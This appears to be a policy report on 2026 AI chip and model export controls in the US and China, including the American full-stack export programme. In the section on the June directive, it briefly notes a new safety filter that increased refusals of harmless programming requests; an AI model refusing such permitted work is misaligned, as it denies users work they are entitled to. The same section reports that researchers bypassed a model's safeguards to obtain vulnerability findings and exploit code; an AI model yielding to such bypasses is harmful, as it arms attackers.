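| American cloud companies abroad | Advance approval, and at most 7% of their computing power in any one middle-tier country | No licence in the five new countries, but monthly reports |
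| Main duty of data centres | Security standards and stock reports for validated companies | Checks on who the customers are and who controls them |
| Unpublished model weights | Licence for models trained with 10^26 operations or more | No control |

The new limit restricts how many chips Chinese companies can use, whereas the Diffusion Rule's limit restricted how many an ordinary buyer, such as a university in Chile, could import in a year. That university can now buy as many chips as it likes. WilmerHale calls the new limit notably low and observes that the Diffusion Rule let a company export more than twice as much without a licence, but this compares limits on different things.

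The destination controls are still tiered. BIS kept its earlier presumptions of denial and approval, and added case-by-case review between them for the five new countries. The order is sometimes odd. A local company in Singapore now has a less favourable starting point than one in Saudi Arabia, where BIS presumes approval, although American companies face looser controls in Singapore than in Saudi Arabia.

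The control on renting sets the same limit for a data centre in Norway as for one in Malaysia, so it is not a tier. Either can serve customers from most of the world without counting chips. Poland and India, which used to complain about quotas, no longer face them. Five other countries can still make part of that complaint, because their companies need permission that their American competitors do not.

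### Doubts about legal authority

American export law covers goods, software and technology. BIS had long advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sent the customer none of these. WilmerHale sees the new rule as a significant exception to that advice. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over cloud access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation. Congress has not passed the bill.

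BIS regulated the rental service indirectly, by attaching the licence requirement to the chips, which it clearly can control, and treating future customers as part of the chips' end use. The House committee had recommended much the same method. It said the bill "would simplify" restrictions on the cloud, which suggests that its members thought some restrictions were possible without the bill. The legal case for this method is stronger for new shipments than for chips that a foreign company already owns, where only a customer's data moves. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition the 90-day licences would lift. An operator that misses the deadline may have a good legal argument, but BIS can still refuse it the next generation of chips.

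BIS's announcement describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual origin that WilmerHale read as a sign of disagreement within the government. Hindustan Times cites a New York Times report alleging that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had tried to weaken the restrictions on selling AI chips to China. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and may still change the rule.

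### Responses in South-East Asia and Brazil

None of the five governments refused to cooperate. Singapore's government called the country "a trusted international business hub" and opened talks with Washington on access for its companies. Thailand's vice-minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the country did not want to become a transit point for American chips going to China, and promised closer scrutiny of data centres. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asked its industry about the likely effects.

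Southeast Asian countries vary in their ability to enforce controls on chips. Maria Monica Wihardja, a researcher at Singapore's ISEAS-Yusof Ishak Institute, explains in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* that Singapore and Malaysia have export control laws, Thailand has not fully implemented its own, and Indonesia relies on scattered customs and trade rules. Someone who re-exports a chip from Indonesia may therefore not break any clear local law. She also thinks that hosting both American and Chinese data centres has made Washington more suspicious of countries that meant to stay neutral.

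Malaysia has the most to lose. It has required permits since July 2025 for American AI chips leaving or crossing the country, according to The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments*, but it was still put on the list. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centres to comply but said Malaysia had received no evidence that any of them had re-exported chips. "We cannot simply accuse," he said, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*.

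His ministry also lacked the information to identify the renters. It had approved 117 data-centre projects but had no details of their Chinese customers, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Operators had never had to disclose their customers, and many had signed confidentiality agreements. Some operators only provide the building, power and cooling for other companies' servers and may not know who uses the chips. Under BIS's presumption, a delivery can be stopped because the users are unknown. Malaysia plans to make data centres declare their controlled chips, but does not expect to put its data-centre bill to parliament until 2027.

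The economic damage is likely to be modest for Malaysia but serious for some companies. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports a worst-case estimate from CIMB, a Malaysian bank. Growth in 2027 could be 0.19 percentage points lower if data centres suffered six months of disruption and builders postponed a quarter of the capacity under construction. Matthias Hendrichs, a Singapore-based adviser to AI companies, expects projects with Chinese links to face months of delay and lenders to wait until they know when chips will arrive. Businesses that rent from American clouds should be affected less than telephone companies, research institutes and governments that want to own their chips.

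Brazil's government set up a task force under two ministers and stressed that the rule was "not a prohibition". The country's software industry association, ABES, objected that Brazilian cloud companies would face slower procedures than American subsidiaries competing for the same customers. A large data-centre project at Pecém, in the north-east, has links to ByteDance. Whether it needs a licence under the control on renting will depend partly on how ByteDance uses the chips, because the control exempts recommending videos but not generating them.

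Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, raised a similar objection on 1 December. He accepted the rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). The licence requirement for Malaysia mainly affects those investors. Even if Anwar keeps the country open to Chinese data centres, he cannot supply them with Nvidia chips.

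## Access to the models themselves

A Malaysian company that cannot buy Nvidia chips can still use an American model over the internet or download a Chinese one. In 2026 the American and Chinese governments moved to control those routes too. In June the US Commerce Department required a licence before any foreigner could use two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic switched both off worldwide. In October China's Ministry of Commerce proposed requiring licences to export the core technology of the country's largest models.

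### Weights, network use and publication

A government can control who receives a model's weights, who uses the model over a network, or whether the developer may publish the weights.

A control on model weights keeps them on servers the developer runs. Officials can enforce it against a known company, as long as nobody steals the weights. BIS put such a control in the AI Diffusion Rule in 2025 and repealed it in November 2026. A control on weights has little effect on ordinary foreign customers, who only need the model's answers.

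A developer can restrict customers who use its models over a network. It handles every request, so it can close an account within minutes, or keep the account open and block certain kinds of work. But it has to know who the customer is, and the payment card and internet address linked to an account do not prove the user's nationality or show whom the user works for. The developer also cannot take back answers and code it has already delivered.

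A government can restrict access to a model's weights only before they are published, by forbidding the developer to post them or requiring it to ask permission first. Once the weights are public, anyone may have a copy, and neither the developer nor its government knows who does.

### The directive of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend software.

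Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, found a way around Fable's safeguards. With the right prompts, Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of the researchers' report. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer.

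Anthropic obeyed the directive but objected that the bypass was minor. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that every model the company tested could write the same exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Anthropic was defending its own product, and the Commerce Department had given no details of its concern that would let outsiders check the company's account. But if the tests are right, the directive denied foreigners a capability they could also get from a Chinese company.

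The case for restricting Mythos was stronger, because in the summer of 2026 a model like it could still do things that Chinese open-weight models could not. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that in July the British and American governments' AI testing institutes compared Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 with leading American models whose safeguards were off. On 41 tasks based on real flaws in a web browser's engine, the best American models gained the ability to run any code in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. On a simulated company network, the strongest American models completed the whole attack in six or seven of ten attempts, and Kimi K3 in one.

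The government relented in stages. On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, "certain trusted partners" and those partners' foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic restored access to the model for some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, remained unavailable to everyone.

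On 30 June Lutnick lifted the requirement for both models. He did so after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for these and future models, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). He kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but led to more refusals of harmless programming requests. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July.

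| Date in 2026 | Fable | Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | General public | A few Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Approved American organisations |
| 1 July | General public | Approved American organisations, with wider access under discussion |
| 1 September (version 5.1) | General public | Vetted partners, in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences |

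The directive first divided users by whether they were American, and later by whether their organisation was approved. From 26 June, a Canadian engineer at an approved American power company could use Mythos 5, but an American at an unapproved company could not. Nationality still affected which organisations were approved, since the first ones were all American and Anthropic was still negotiating for its international partners.

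Another difference from the chip tiers is that these classes limit which of a model's abilities people can use, whereas BIS limited the number of chips a country could buy. The public and the approved organisations use the same underlying model, but the public's version has more abilities blocked.

### The legal grounds and the court case

Lutnick issued the directive as an "is-informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department require one company to get a licence without publishing a rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two powers he cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A BIS regulation allows the department to require a licence when goods might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China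 and Russia.

Mayer Brown's lawyers considered this use of both powers new. The 2025 control covered a model's weights, but Lutnick appeared to treat the model itself as controlled technology. Export law defines technology as information required to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter did not identify any such item.

Lutnick also treated use over a network as an export. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software was not an export, and it still had those opinions on its website.

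The lawyers accepted that foreign intelligence services might well want such models. But they objected that a regulation about particular countries could hardly justify requiring a licence for every foreigner, whatever their purpose.

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. It sued in Washington on 23 June and asked the judge to cancel the directive, according to The Next Web (2026). The company argued that the government had exceeded its powers under several laws, including the Export Control Reform Act.

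A week later the Commerce Department lifted the requirement, which left the judge little to cancel. Legion could still argue that Lutnick had kept the right to reimpose the controls. No ruling was publicly known by early December 2026, so it remains unsettled whether using a model over a network counts as an export.

### Trusted partners after June

The government already had a plan for staged releases when it sent the directive. On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. The order required officials to create a secret test of models' hacking abilities and decide which results would make a model a "covered frontier model". A developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to trusted partners, chosen jointly by the developer and the government. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government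 Review of AI Models* quotes a clause ruling out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" under this part of the order.

The scheme was therefore voluntary, although the law firm Ropes & Gray warned in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that companies could come to treat it as an obligation. OpenAI gave that view some support on 26 June, two weeks after Anthropic had lost its newest products, when it limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI shared the partners' names with the government and called the arrangement a short-term step. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process was not "optimal".

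Officials finished the framework by early August and went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House, but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that companies would keep the models in high-security environments and log who used them, and that officials from several agencies would share the review. But Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) found that the public and much of the industry did not know which models were covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners would be. It was also unclear whether a foreign government could become a trusted partner. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and there is no sign that the White House has released it since.

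On 29 September the heads of six AI companies, including OpenAI's president and Anthropic's chief executive, signed a further accord with Trump. They promised internal controls, outside audits and board supervision. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord covers how companies manage their models and adds no regulatory requirements.

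Staged access has nevertheless continued. When Anthropic replaced both models on 1 September, it again offered Fable to everyone and Mythos only to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). But Anthropic had restricted Mythos this way before the directive, so the government's framework may not be the reason it did so again.

The secrecy makes the system hard for other countries to use. A Polish bank that wants to use Mythos to check its software has no published standard to meet, and neither does its government. Critics also worry about favouritism inside the United States. Londoño, of the Cato Institute, told PBS that the order gave the director of the National Security Agency so much discretion that the government could use it against companies it was in conflict with, such as Anthropic.

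There was no agreed way to judge a bypass either. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They would score each technique by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score close to zero for added ability. An agreed scale would have given both sides a shared basis for argument on 12 June, although the companies drafting it would also be subject to it.

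### China's consultations and the October draft

Chinese officials began closed-door talks in June 2026 about foreign access to the country's best models. The Ministry of Commerce led the talks and consulted Alibaba, ByteDance, Zhipu and other companies. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) cites press reports that officials were considering whether to stop foreigners from downloading the most advanced weights while letting them use the models online. Companies warned that this would make it harder for them to compete abroad.

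Reports that summer described a three-level scheme in which companies would file a notice for basic models, pass a security review for stronger ones, and keep the most capable ones for domestic use only. The scheme was never a rule, and Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* explained in July that the evidence for it consisted of reported meetings and one unofficial proposal from a roundtable of legal scholars.

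On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement 48, a draft that would add 40 technologies to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI. The ministries would ban the export of six of them and require a licence for the other 17, according to the law firm JT&N's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

Later accounts differ on whether China now controls the export of its models, because only part of the announcement was binding. The ministries required companies, with immediate effect, to register exports of the listed technologies beforehand, including these models. The bans and licences were proposals, open for comment until 15 November. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) still described them as a draft on 20 November, and no final version had come to light by early December.

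Registration has not stopped Chinese companies from publishing. By 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered, published models and licensed technology abroad, according to a state broadcaster's social media account quoted in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*.

### Which Chinese models the draft would cover

The main entry covers the core technology of large models: their weights, source code, architecture and training methods, along with versions saved during training. A model qualifies if it took at least 10^26 operations to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten.

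The number of operations matches the threshold in the Diffusion Rule. No released Chinese model had reached it by 20 October, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The largest training runs had used about a fifth that many. But four Chinese models had more than two trillion parameters, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max.

Many Chinese developers use a design called mixture of experts, which can put a model over one threshold but not the other. Such a model uses only a small part of its parameters for each piece of text, so training takes far fewer operations than its size suggests. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has, as its name indicates, 2.4 trillion parameters, with 95 billion active at a time. N in the formula 6 × N × D is the number of active parameters, so Alibaba would need to train it on about 175 trillion pieces of text to reach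 10^26 operations. If every parameter were active, about 7 trillion would be enough.

The ranking test is vaguer because a model could qualify through its performance, safety, training efficiency or number of uses, and the ministries did not choose an official ranking. ChinaTalk notes that rankings often disagree and that counting uses could cover weaker models, so a cheap model might need an export licence because it was popular.

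Under another entry, the ministries would ban the export of models trained on "core data" and offered as services, and require a licence for those trained on "important data", meaning information that could endanger national security or social stability if leaked. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* links important data to the size threshold, but Akin and JT&N list them as separate grounds for requiring a licence.

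What a company must do also depends on how it supplies the model. For a model in the licensed category, the Commerce Ministry's explanation of the draft, reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), gives these answers:

| How foreigners would get the model | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Over a network, through an app, website or programming interface | No export licence |
| From a copy in the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Licence, which could be automatic |
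| From a copy installed on other infrastructure abroad | Licence |
| By downloading newly published weights | Automatic licence |
| By downloading weights that were already public | Outside the controls |

This is much milder than the scheme reported in the summer. The ministries proposed no general ban on exporting the most capable models, and reserved prohibition for core data and for particular uses such as automated cyberattacks. They also promised easier terms for technology exports between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025. If they do so, China will have its own group of favoured countries.

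The ministry cited safety and said it wanted to keep AI under human control. According to ChinaTalk, the entry on large models is mainly meant to protect intellectual property. An automatic licence would serve neither aim very well when a company publishes its weights, but it would give officials a record of each release and a procedure they could later tighten.

### Control before and after publication

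The American and Chinese governments have each tried to control the way their own leading developers usually supply models to foreigners. The United States restricted the use of models over a network and has dropped its control on weights, while China proposed to control weights but not network use.

The two governments also followed different procedures. The Commerce Department acted against one company by letter, without notice, and reversed itself within 18 days. China's ministries published numerical thresholds and allowed a month for comments. A foreign customer can therefore read more about China's plans than about the American framework. But the Chinese rules are still a draft and provide for automatic licences, so it is not yet clear how officials would treat a model they did not want to release.

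The American method gives a government more power over current users. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that access to leading models is now a privilege that the country where they are made can withdraw within days. Beijing could gain similar power if foreigners rented Chinese models instead of downloading them, because a Chinese operator would then handle their requests. The limits on downloading that officials considered in the summer would have pushed customers toward renting.

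Once a model's weights are public, nobody can cut off access to them. The model runs without contacting its developer, and every copy works as well as the original. The developer can delete its own copy or change the licence terms for the next version, and a court can order a website to remove the file. But to recall the model, a government would have to find every copy on every private server and disk in the world, including versions that users have modified and renamed.

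The files are also easy to store. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, compressed to four bits each, take up 1.4 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. Running the model is harder, since the weights alone would fill the memory of 18 H100 chips. Export controls on chips can therefore still limit who runs a published model and how many people they can serve, but 18 chips are few enough for a smuggler to carry or a university to buy.

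Beijing can therefore control only what its companies publish next. ChinaTalk points out that the exemption for public technology gives these companies a reason to release large models before the final rules are issued. Anyone who downloads one of those models can keep it, but has no right to the next version.

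## American full-stack export packages

In July 2025, two months after announcing the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration set up a programme to sell American technology to other countries. Limits on chips and models do not give those countries a reason to choose it. Under the programme, companies form groups that offer full-stack packages, covering every layer from chips to finished applications, and American officials promote them to foreign governments and businesses. Officials first called the programme the American AI Exports Program and now call it the American SI Exports Program.

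### Why sell whole systems

The administration believes that buyers will stay with the AI systems they choose early. The Export-Import Bank of the United States (EXIM), which lends money to support American exports, launched a special line of AI finance in May 2026. It promised to spread American systems "before our competitors can gain ground" and to have allies build on them (EXIM, 2026). A ministry that has trained its staff and written its software for one supplier's system has reasons to keep it, although how strongly such purchases bind a buyer is disputed.

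Selling every layer together also assumes that buyers would rather deal with one group of suppliers than assemble a system themselves. That is plausible for a small country with few engineers, but less so for Saudi Arabia's Humain, which already buys chips from both Nvidia and AMD. Commerce Department officials were also unsure, and in October 2025 they used the Federal Register to ask companies whether to encourage modular offers and what difficulties a group might have in covering every layer.

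In the same request, officials asked how far they should use the programme to promote American technical standards abroad. They later required applicants to describe each package's security measures and the cybersecurity standards behind them, such as those of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A foreign ministry that bought a package would run its systems according to those standards, and its local contractors would have to learn them. But applicants could use "comparable frameworks" suited to the buyer's market, so a sale would not always spread American standards.

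### The order and the call for proposals

President Trump signed Executive Order 14320 on 23 July 2025 to extend American leadership in AI and make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. The order required the Commerce Department to invite proposals from consortia of companies. Each consortium had to name its target countries or regions, explain who would build, own and run the data centres, list the federal help it wanted, and comply with export controls.

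The department planned two kinds of consortium, "pre-set" and "on-demand" (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase*, 2026). A pre-set consortium is a standing team with a complete package and needs no particular buyer. An on-demand consortium forms around one foreign deal and supplies only the layers that deal requires.

Applications for the standing teams opened on 1 April 2026 and closed on 30 June. The detailed rules are in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). They divide the stack into five layers, with separate layers for data and security:

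| Layer | What it includes | Who may supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chips, servers, storage, networking, cloud services | At least 51% of the value should be American |
| Data | Tools to collect, clean and label data | American or foreign companies |
| Models | Large general models or specialised ones | Owners at least 51% American, with an exception for open-weight models |
| Security | Protection for models, data and equipment | American or foreign companies |
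| Applications | Products for schools, hospitals, farms, armed forces and other users | American or foreign companies |

The lead company, or "anchor member", and its ultimate parent must be American. The biggest supplier in each layer must belong to the consortium. No member, subcontractor or local partner can be based in a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China, or be controlled by such a country or its nationals.

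The 51% rule for hardware is awkward for an industry that makes its best chips in Taiwan. American content means value from manufacturing in the United States, including American parts, assembly and related services. Suppose a package's hardware consists of $70 million of Nvidia processors and $30 million of servers and cooling equipment built in Texas. If none of the processors' value counted, the American share would be 30%, even though Nvidia designed them in California. The consortium might be able to claim some of Nvidia's work as a related service. If the package still fell short, officials could ask for changes or accept it anyway, because 51% is a presumption and not a strict minimum.

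The rules treat allies' models differently from Chinese ones. An American company could include an open-weight model from Mistral, the French developer, if it handled the installation, further training, security and support itself. It could not include an Alibaba model, even if it ran the model on its own servers in the United States.

The department also allows "National Champion Enterprises" in exceptional cases. These are foreign companies that supply the models, or the largest share of the hardware, in a package for their own country. Mistral could therefore provide an unpublished model for a package offered to France, but not for one offered to Germany.

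The law firm Simpson Thacher expects these rules to affect companies outside the programme too. Its *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026) advises companies to examine their own and their contractors' ties to Chinese technology, and says the rules could affect collaboration in the industry in the long term. A software company that hopes to join a consortium therefore has a reason to avoid Chinese models now.

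These conditions apply to sellers. A government that buys a package does not have to remove Huawei equipment from its other systems, whereas validated end users under the Diffusion Rule had to remove Chinese AI chips they depended on. Officials can still impose conditions on a buyer through the export licence. But under the programme's terms alone, a customer could rely partly on the American stack without joining an American technology bloc.

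### How officials chose the packages

The commerce secretary decides whether a package is in the national interest, after consulting the Departments of State, War and Energy and the White House science office. Officials consider whether the proposal follows the rules, serves the aims of the executive order, protects national security and has sound cybersecurity. They favour markets where American help could sway a buyer choosing between American and Chinese technology.

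There is no limit on the number of packages, and the department promised to designate every proposal it found to be in the national interest. There is also no scoring formula, so applicants could not work out their chances, much like the buyers who negotiate for chips one deal at a time.

By July the department had received 78 applications. It had planned to check each one for completeness within 14 business days and decide within 60 days after that. On this timetable, even a consortium that applied on the last day would have had an answer by about 19 September, unless officials asked it for more information. The department published its first list on 16 November, with 33 consortia, or 42% of the applications. Unsuccessful applicants may revise and resubmit their proposals.

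Only 19 companies lead the 33 consortia, because several lead more than one. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* names Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake and the security company Palo Alto Networks among the leaders.

Salesforce, which sells business software, leads another consortium. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes a package that runs on the company's existing cloud system and uses Informatica's software to manage data. Customers would use AI agents built on Salesforce's own xGen models or on other companies' models. Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries, so it will be hard to tell which of its future sales result from the programme.

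The on-demand route opened on 30 November. IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海* reports that both kinds of consortium get the same government support. It also cites a Wall Street Journal report that the administration plans to name more than 25 "AI National Champions", possibly including Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, and help them win foreign customers. This is a separate plan for American companies, despite the similar name.

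### What a designation gives

American commercial diplomats show foreign buyers a "menu" of designated packages. Officials can introduce the consortium behind a package to foreign governments, argue for it when a contract is at stake and present it at official events. BIS gives priority to licence applications for the consortium's deals, and the Commerce Department refers it to federal lenders.

None of this guarantees a sale, a licence or a loan. If a consortium wants to sell 5,000 advanced chips to a Saudi ministry, BIS may review the application sooner, but the export still needs a licence. A lender will still check whether the ministry can repay. The US government may also support a rival consortium, or an American company outside the programme, bidding for the same contract.

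The programme's website, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia*, offers "priority access to federal financing", but the call for proposals promises only priority in passing financing requests to lenders, each of which judges them by its own standards. Designation itself comes with no subsidy, and any public money would come from the lenders.

### Export-Import Bank finance

Congress set up the Export-Import Bank in its current form in 1945. The Congressional Research Service's *Export-Import Bank of the United States* explains that the government owns the bank, which supports exports that private lenders will not finance on acceptable terms. Nextgov/FCW's *Export-Import Bank set to consider framework backing US AI exports* (2026) reported that the bank's board was about to vote on an AI plan while the administration was still debating sales of advanced chips. The bank launched the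 plan as ExportAI on 21 May 2026. It is now called ExportSI, after an executive order of 29 September changed the government's term for AI.

The plan covers all five layers of the stack. The bank offers insurance and loan guarantees for sales with medium repayment periods, and guarantees and direct loans for sales with longer periods. Under a guarantee, the bank repays a private lender if the foreign buyer defaults.

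A Commerce Department designation lets the bank count some foreign parts of a system when it calculates how much to finance. In the bank's example, this raises its support by more than $80 million, or about a third, which implies an increase from roughly $240 million to $320 million. For a server with Taiwanese chips and Korean memory, this could be the designation's most valuable benefit. Exporters also submit a simple statement of where the parts come from instead of a detailed certificate.

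The US Export-Import Bank is small compared with the AI industry. The National's *US Exim Bank faces December renewal deadline* (2026) puts its approvals for all kinds of exports at $8.7 billion in the 2025 financial year. The bank's legal authority expires on 31 December 2026 unless Congress renews it.

Critics call the bank corporate welfare that distorts markets and puts taxpayers' money at risk. Its defenders can point to a 2024 Stanford University study, which found that the global sales of companies relying on the bank fell by 18% between 2015 and 2019. For most of that period the bank could not approve large deals. The study suggests that such finance helps exporters, but it does not show whether the leading AI companies need it. The better argument for AI loans is that many buyers lack capital, even if sellers such as Nvidia have plenty.

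A second government lender, the US International Development Finance Corporation (DFC), can also invest in projects directly and insure them against political risks. The Tribune's *US International Development Finance Corporation announces more than $8 bn in investments* lists the deals the DFC's board approved in September 2026, including finance for Vodafone Ukraine's mobile network and a stake in WIOCC, which provides digital infrastructure in Africa. AI services need networks like these, but neither deal was for a full-stack package.

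### El Salvador and Qatar

No completed sale of a designated package was publicly known by early December 2026. The best documented prospect is in El Salvador. E&N's *El Salvador* describes a consortium led by Dell, whose equipment would use Nvidia's chips and software. The country's data and models would stay on servers inside its borders. E&N notes that real control would also depend on who runs the system, who grants access to it and who provides technical support.

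The offer is less complete than the term "full-stack" suggests. It focuses on computing and data equipment, with security products and sector-specific applications to follow. The Commerce Department had said it would interpret the five layers broadly, and it seems to have done so here. The listing does not specify the amount of computing power or the institutions that would use it.

Money is the main obstacle. According to E&N's *EE.UU. considera financiar centros de datos en El Salvador*, the Export-Import Bank and DFC are discussing finance for a data centre linked to Dell and Nvidia, but neither has committed money. The Salvadoran state would own the building. Stacy Herbert, who heads the country's National Bitcoin Office, expects construction to start in the first half of 2027 if the project gets the finance. Dell and Nvidia declined to comment.

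Qatar has gone much further with a different kind of agreement. *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2026) announced in November that the deal would allow exports of advanced American chips worth tens of billions of dollars, several times what the Export-Import Bank approves in a year. Washington negotiated the deal with a government and described it as a chip deal, so it looks more like the earlier Gulf deals than a full-stack export package.

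### Pax Silica

The packages are meant to create demand for American systems, while Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, deals with the supplies needed to build them. Its signatories agree, in a declaration rather than a treaty, to cooperate on secure supply chains for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Australia, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom were among the first to sign, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India followed early in 2026. In August the State Department added a programme to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

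El Salvador is an example of how the two policies can overlap. Its foreign ministry announced in June 2026 that it had signed a joint statement on AI under Pax Silica. Five months later, Washington had a package ready for the country, and Japan's foreign ministry listed it among the signatories of the main declaration. But a country does not have to sign Pax Silica to receive an offer, because the Commerce Department let consortia propose packages for any foreign market.

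The rule on American content also limits what the partners can sell through the packages. South Korean memory, Japanese components, and everything TSMC makes in Taiwan must fit within the 49% of a package's hardware value that can be foreign. Washington is asking these countries to help secure the supply chain while favoring packages that get most of their value from American factories.

The Export-Import Bank supports both supply and demand, so it could lend to a mine whose metals go into AI hardware and to the foreign ministry that buys the hardware. Mining made up 40.3% of the bank's total exposure in the 2026 financial year, and the bank has put $10 billion into Project Vault, an American stockpile of critical minerals.

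Signing has not protected countries from American controls. Singapore was one of the first signatories, yet in November 2026 BIS listed it among five countries whose own companies need licences for advanced chips.

### Single layers, prices and open-weight models

Many buyers may want only one layer. Qatar's agreement is about chips, and a ministry that is happy with its local cloud company may want only a model. The programme allows this. A standing consortium must be able to supply all five layers, but customers can choose among them, and the on-demand route has no such requirement. This flexibility makes the programme more useful to buyers, but it also weakens the case for organising it around full stacks, since a country that buys only American chips can still run Chinese models on them.

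Price is another worry, but outsiders can hardly judge it. The El Salvador listing does not specify the equipment, so they cannot compare its cost with that of a Chinese offer. Cheap loans would help a buyer pay but would not lower the running costs of an expensive model.

American companies were also weak in open-weight models, which matter to governments that want to keep a model on their own machines. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and the programme excludes them. On 1 December 2026, two weeks after the department named the first consortia, Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model promoted as an American alternative. Ergo gives American consortia another open-weight model to offer, though a buyer outside the programme could still download a Chinese one for free.

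### Promotion and control at the same time

The Commerce Department named the 33 consortia on the same day it announced its new controls on renting out chips and on exports to five more countries. American sellers could thus visit a Brazilian company in the same week that it became subject to a new licence requirement.

Officials would answer that the two policies fit together, because the controls are aimed at Chinese users and smugglers, and the packages at everyone else. The details partly support this. In the five countries, the Bureau of Industry and Security exempts recipients with American parent companies from the new licence requirement, and designated consortia get priority when a licence is needed. The argument is more convincing to a buyer who is content to rent chips from an American company than to one who wants to own them.

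Trump's remarks are harder to reconcile with the programme. On 20 November, four days after the consortia were announced, he threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad. He said that China would otherwise "take all of them", according to AP's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*. *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) notes that Trump had not yet discussed the idea with his officials and did not explain how the tax would work. He singled out a project in Finland, where Google plans to invest $15 billion.

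TechRadar's *'We're going to keep it all in this country'* warns that such a policy could clash with foreign customers' demands to control their data, especially in Europe, and cost American companies business. A package like the one for El Salvador might escape the tax, because the Salvadoran state would own the data centre and Dell would only supply it. American cloud companies that own their foreign sites would be more exposed to it, even in the five countries where the November rules let them operate without a licence.

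## The Chinese AI stack and its export

The American packages exclude Chinese suppliers, but China has its own companies in every layer of the AI stack. Huawei alone makes chips, servers, networking equipment and programming tools, and runs a cloud business. China could in principle export whole systems too, but so far it mostly exports models. Anyone can download models from DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen) and Moonshot (Kimi), while Huawei makes so few AI chips that it sells them mainly to customers in China.

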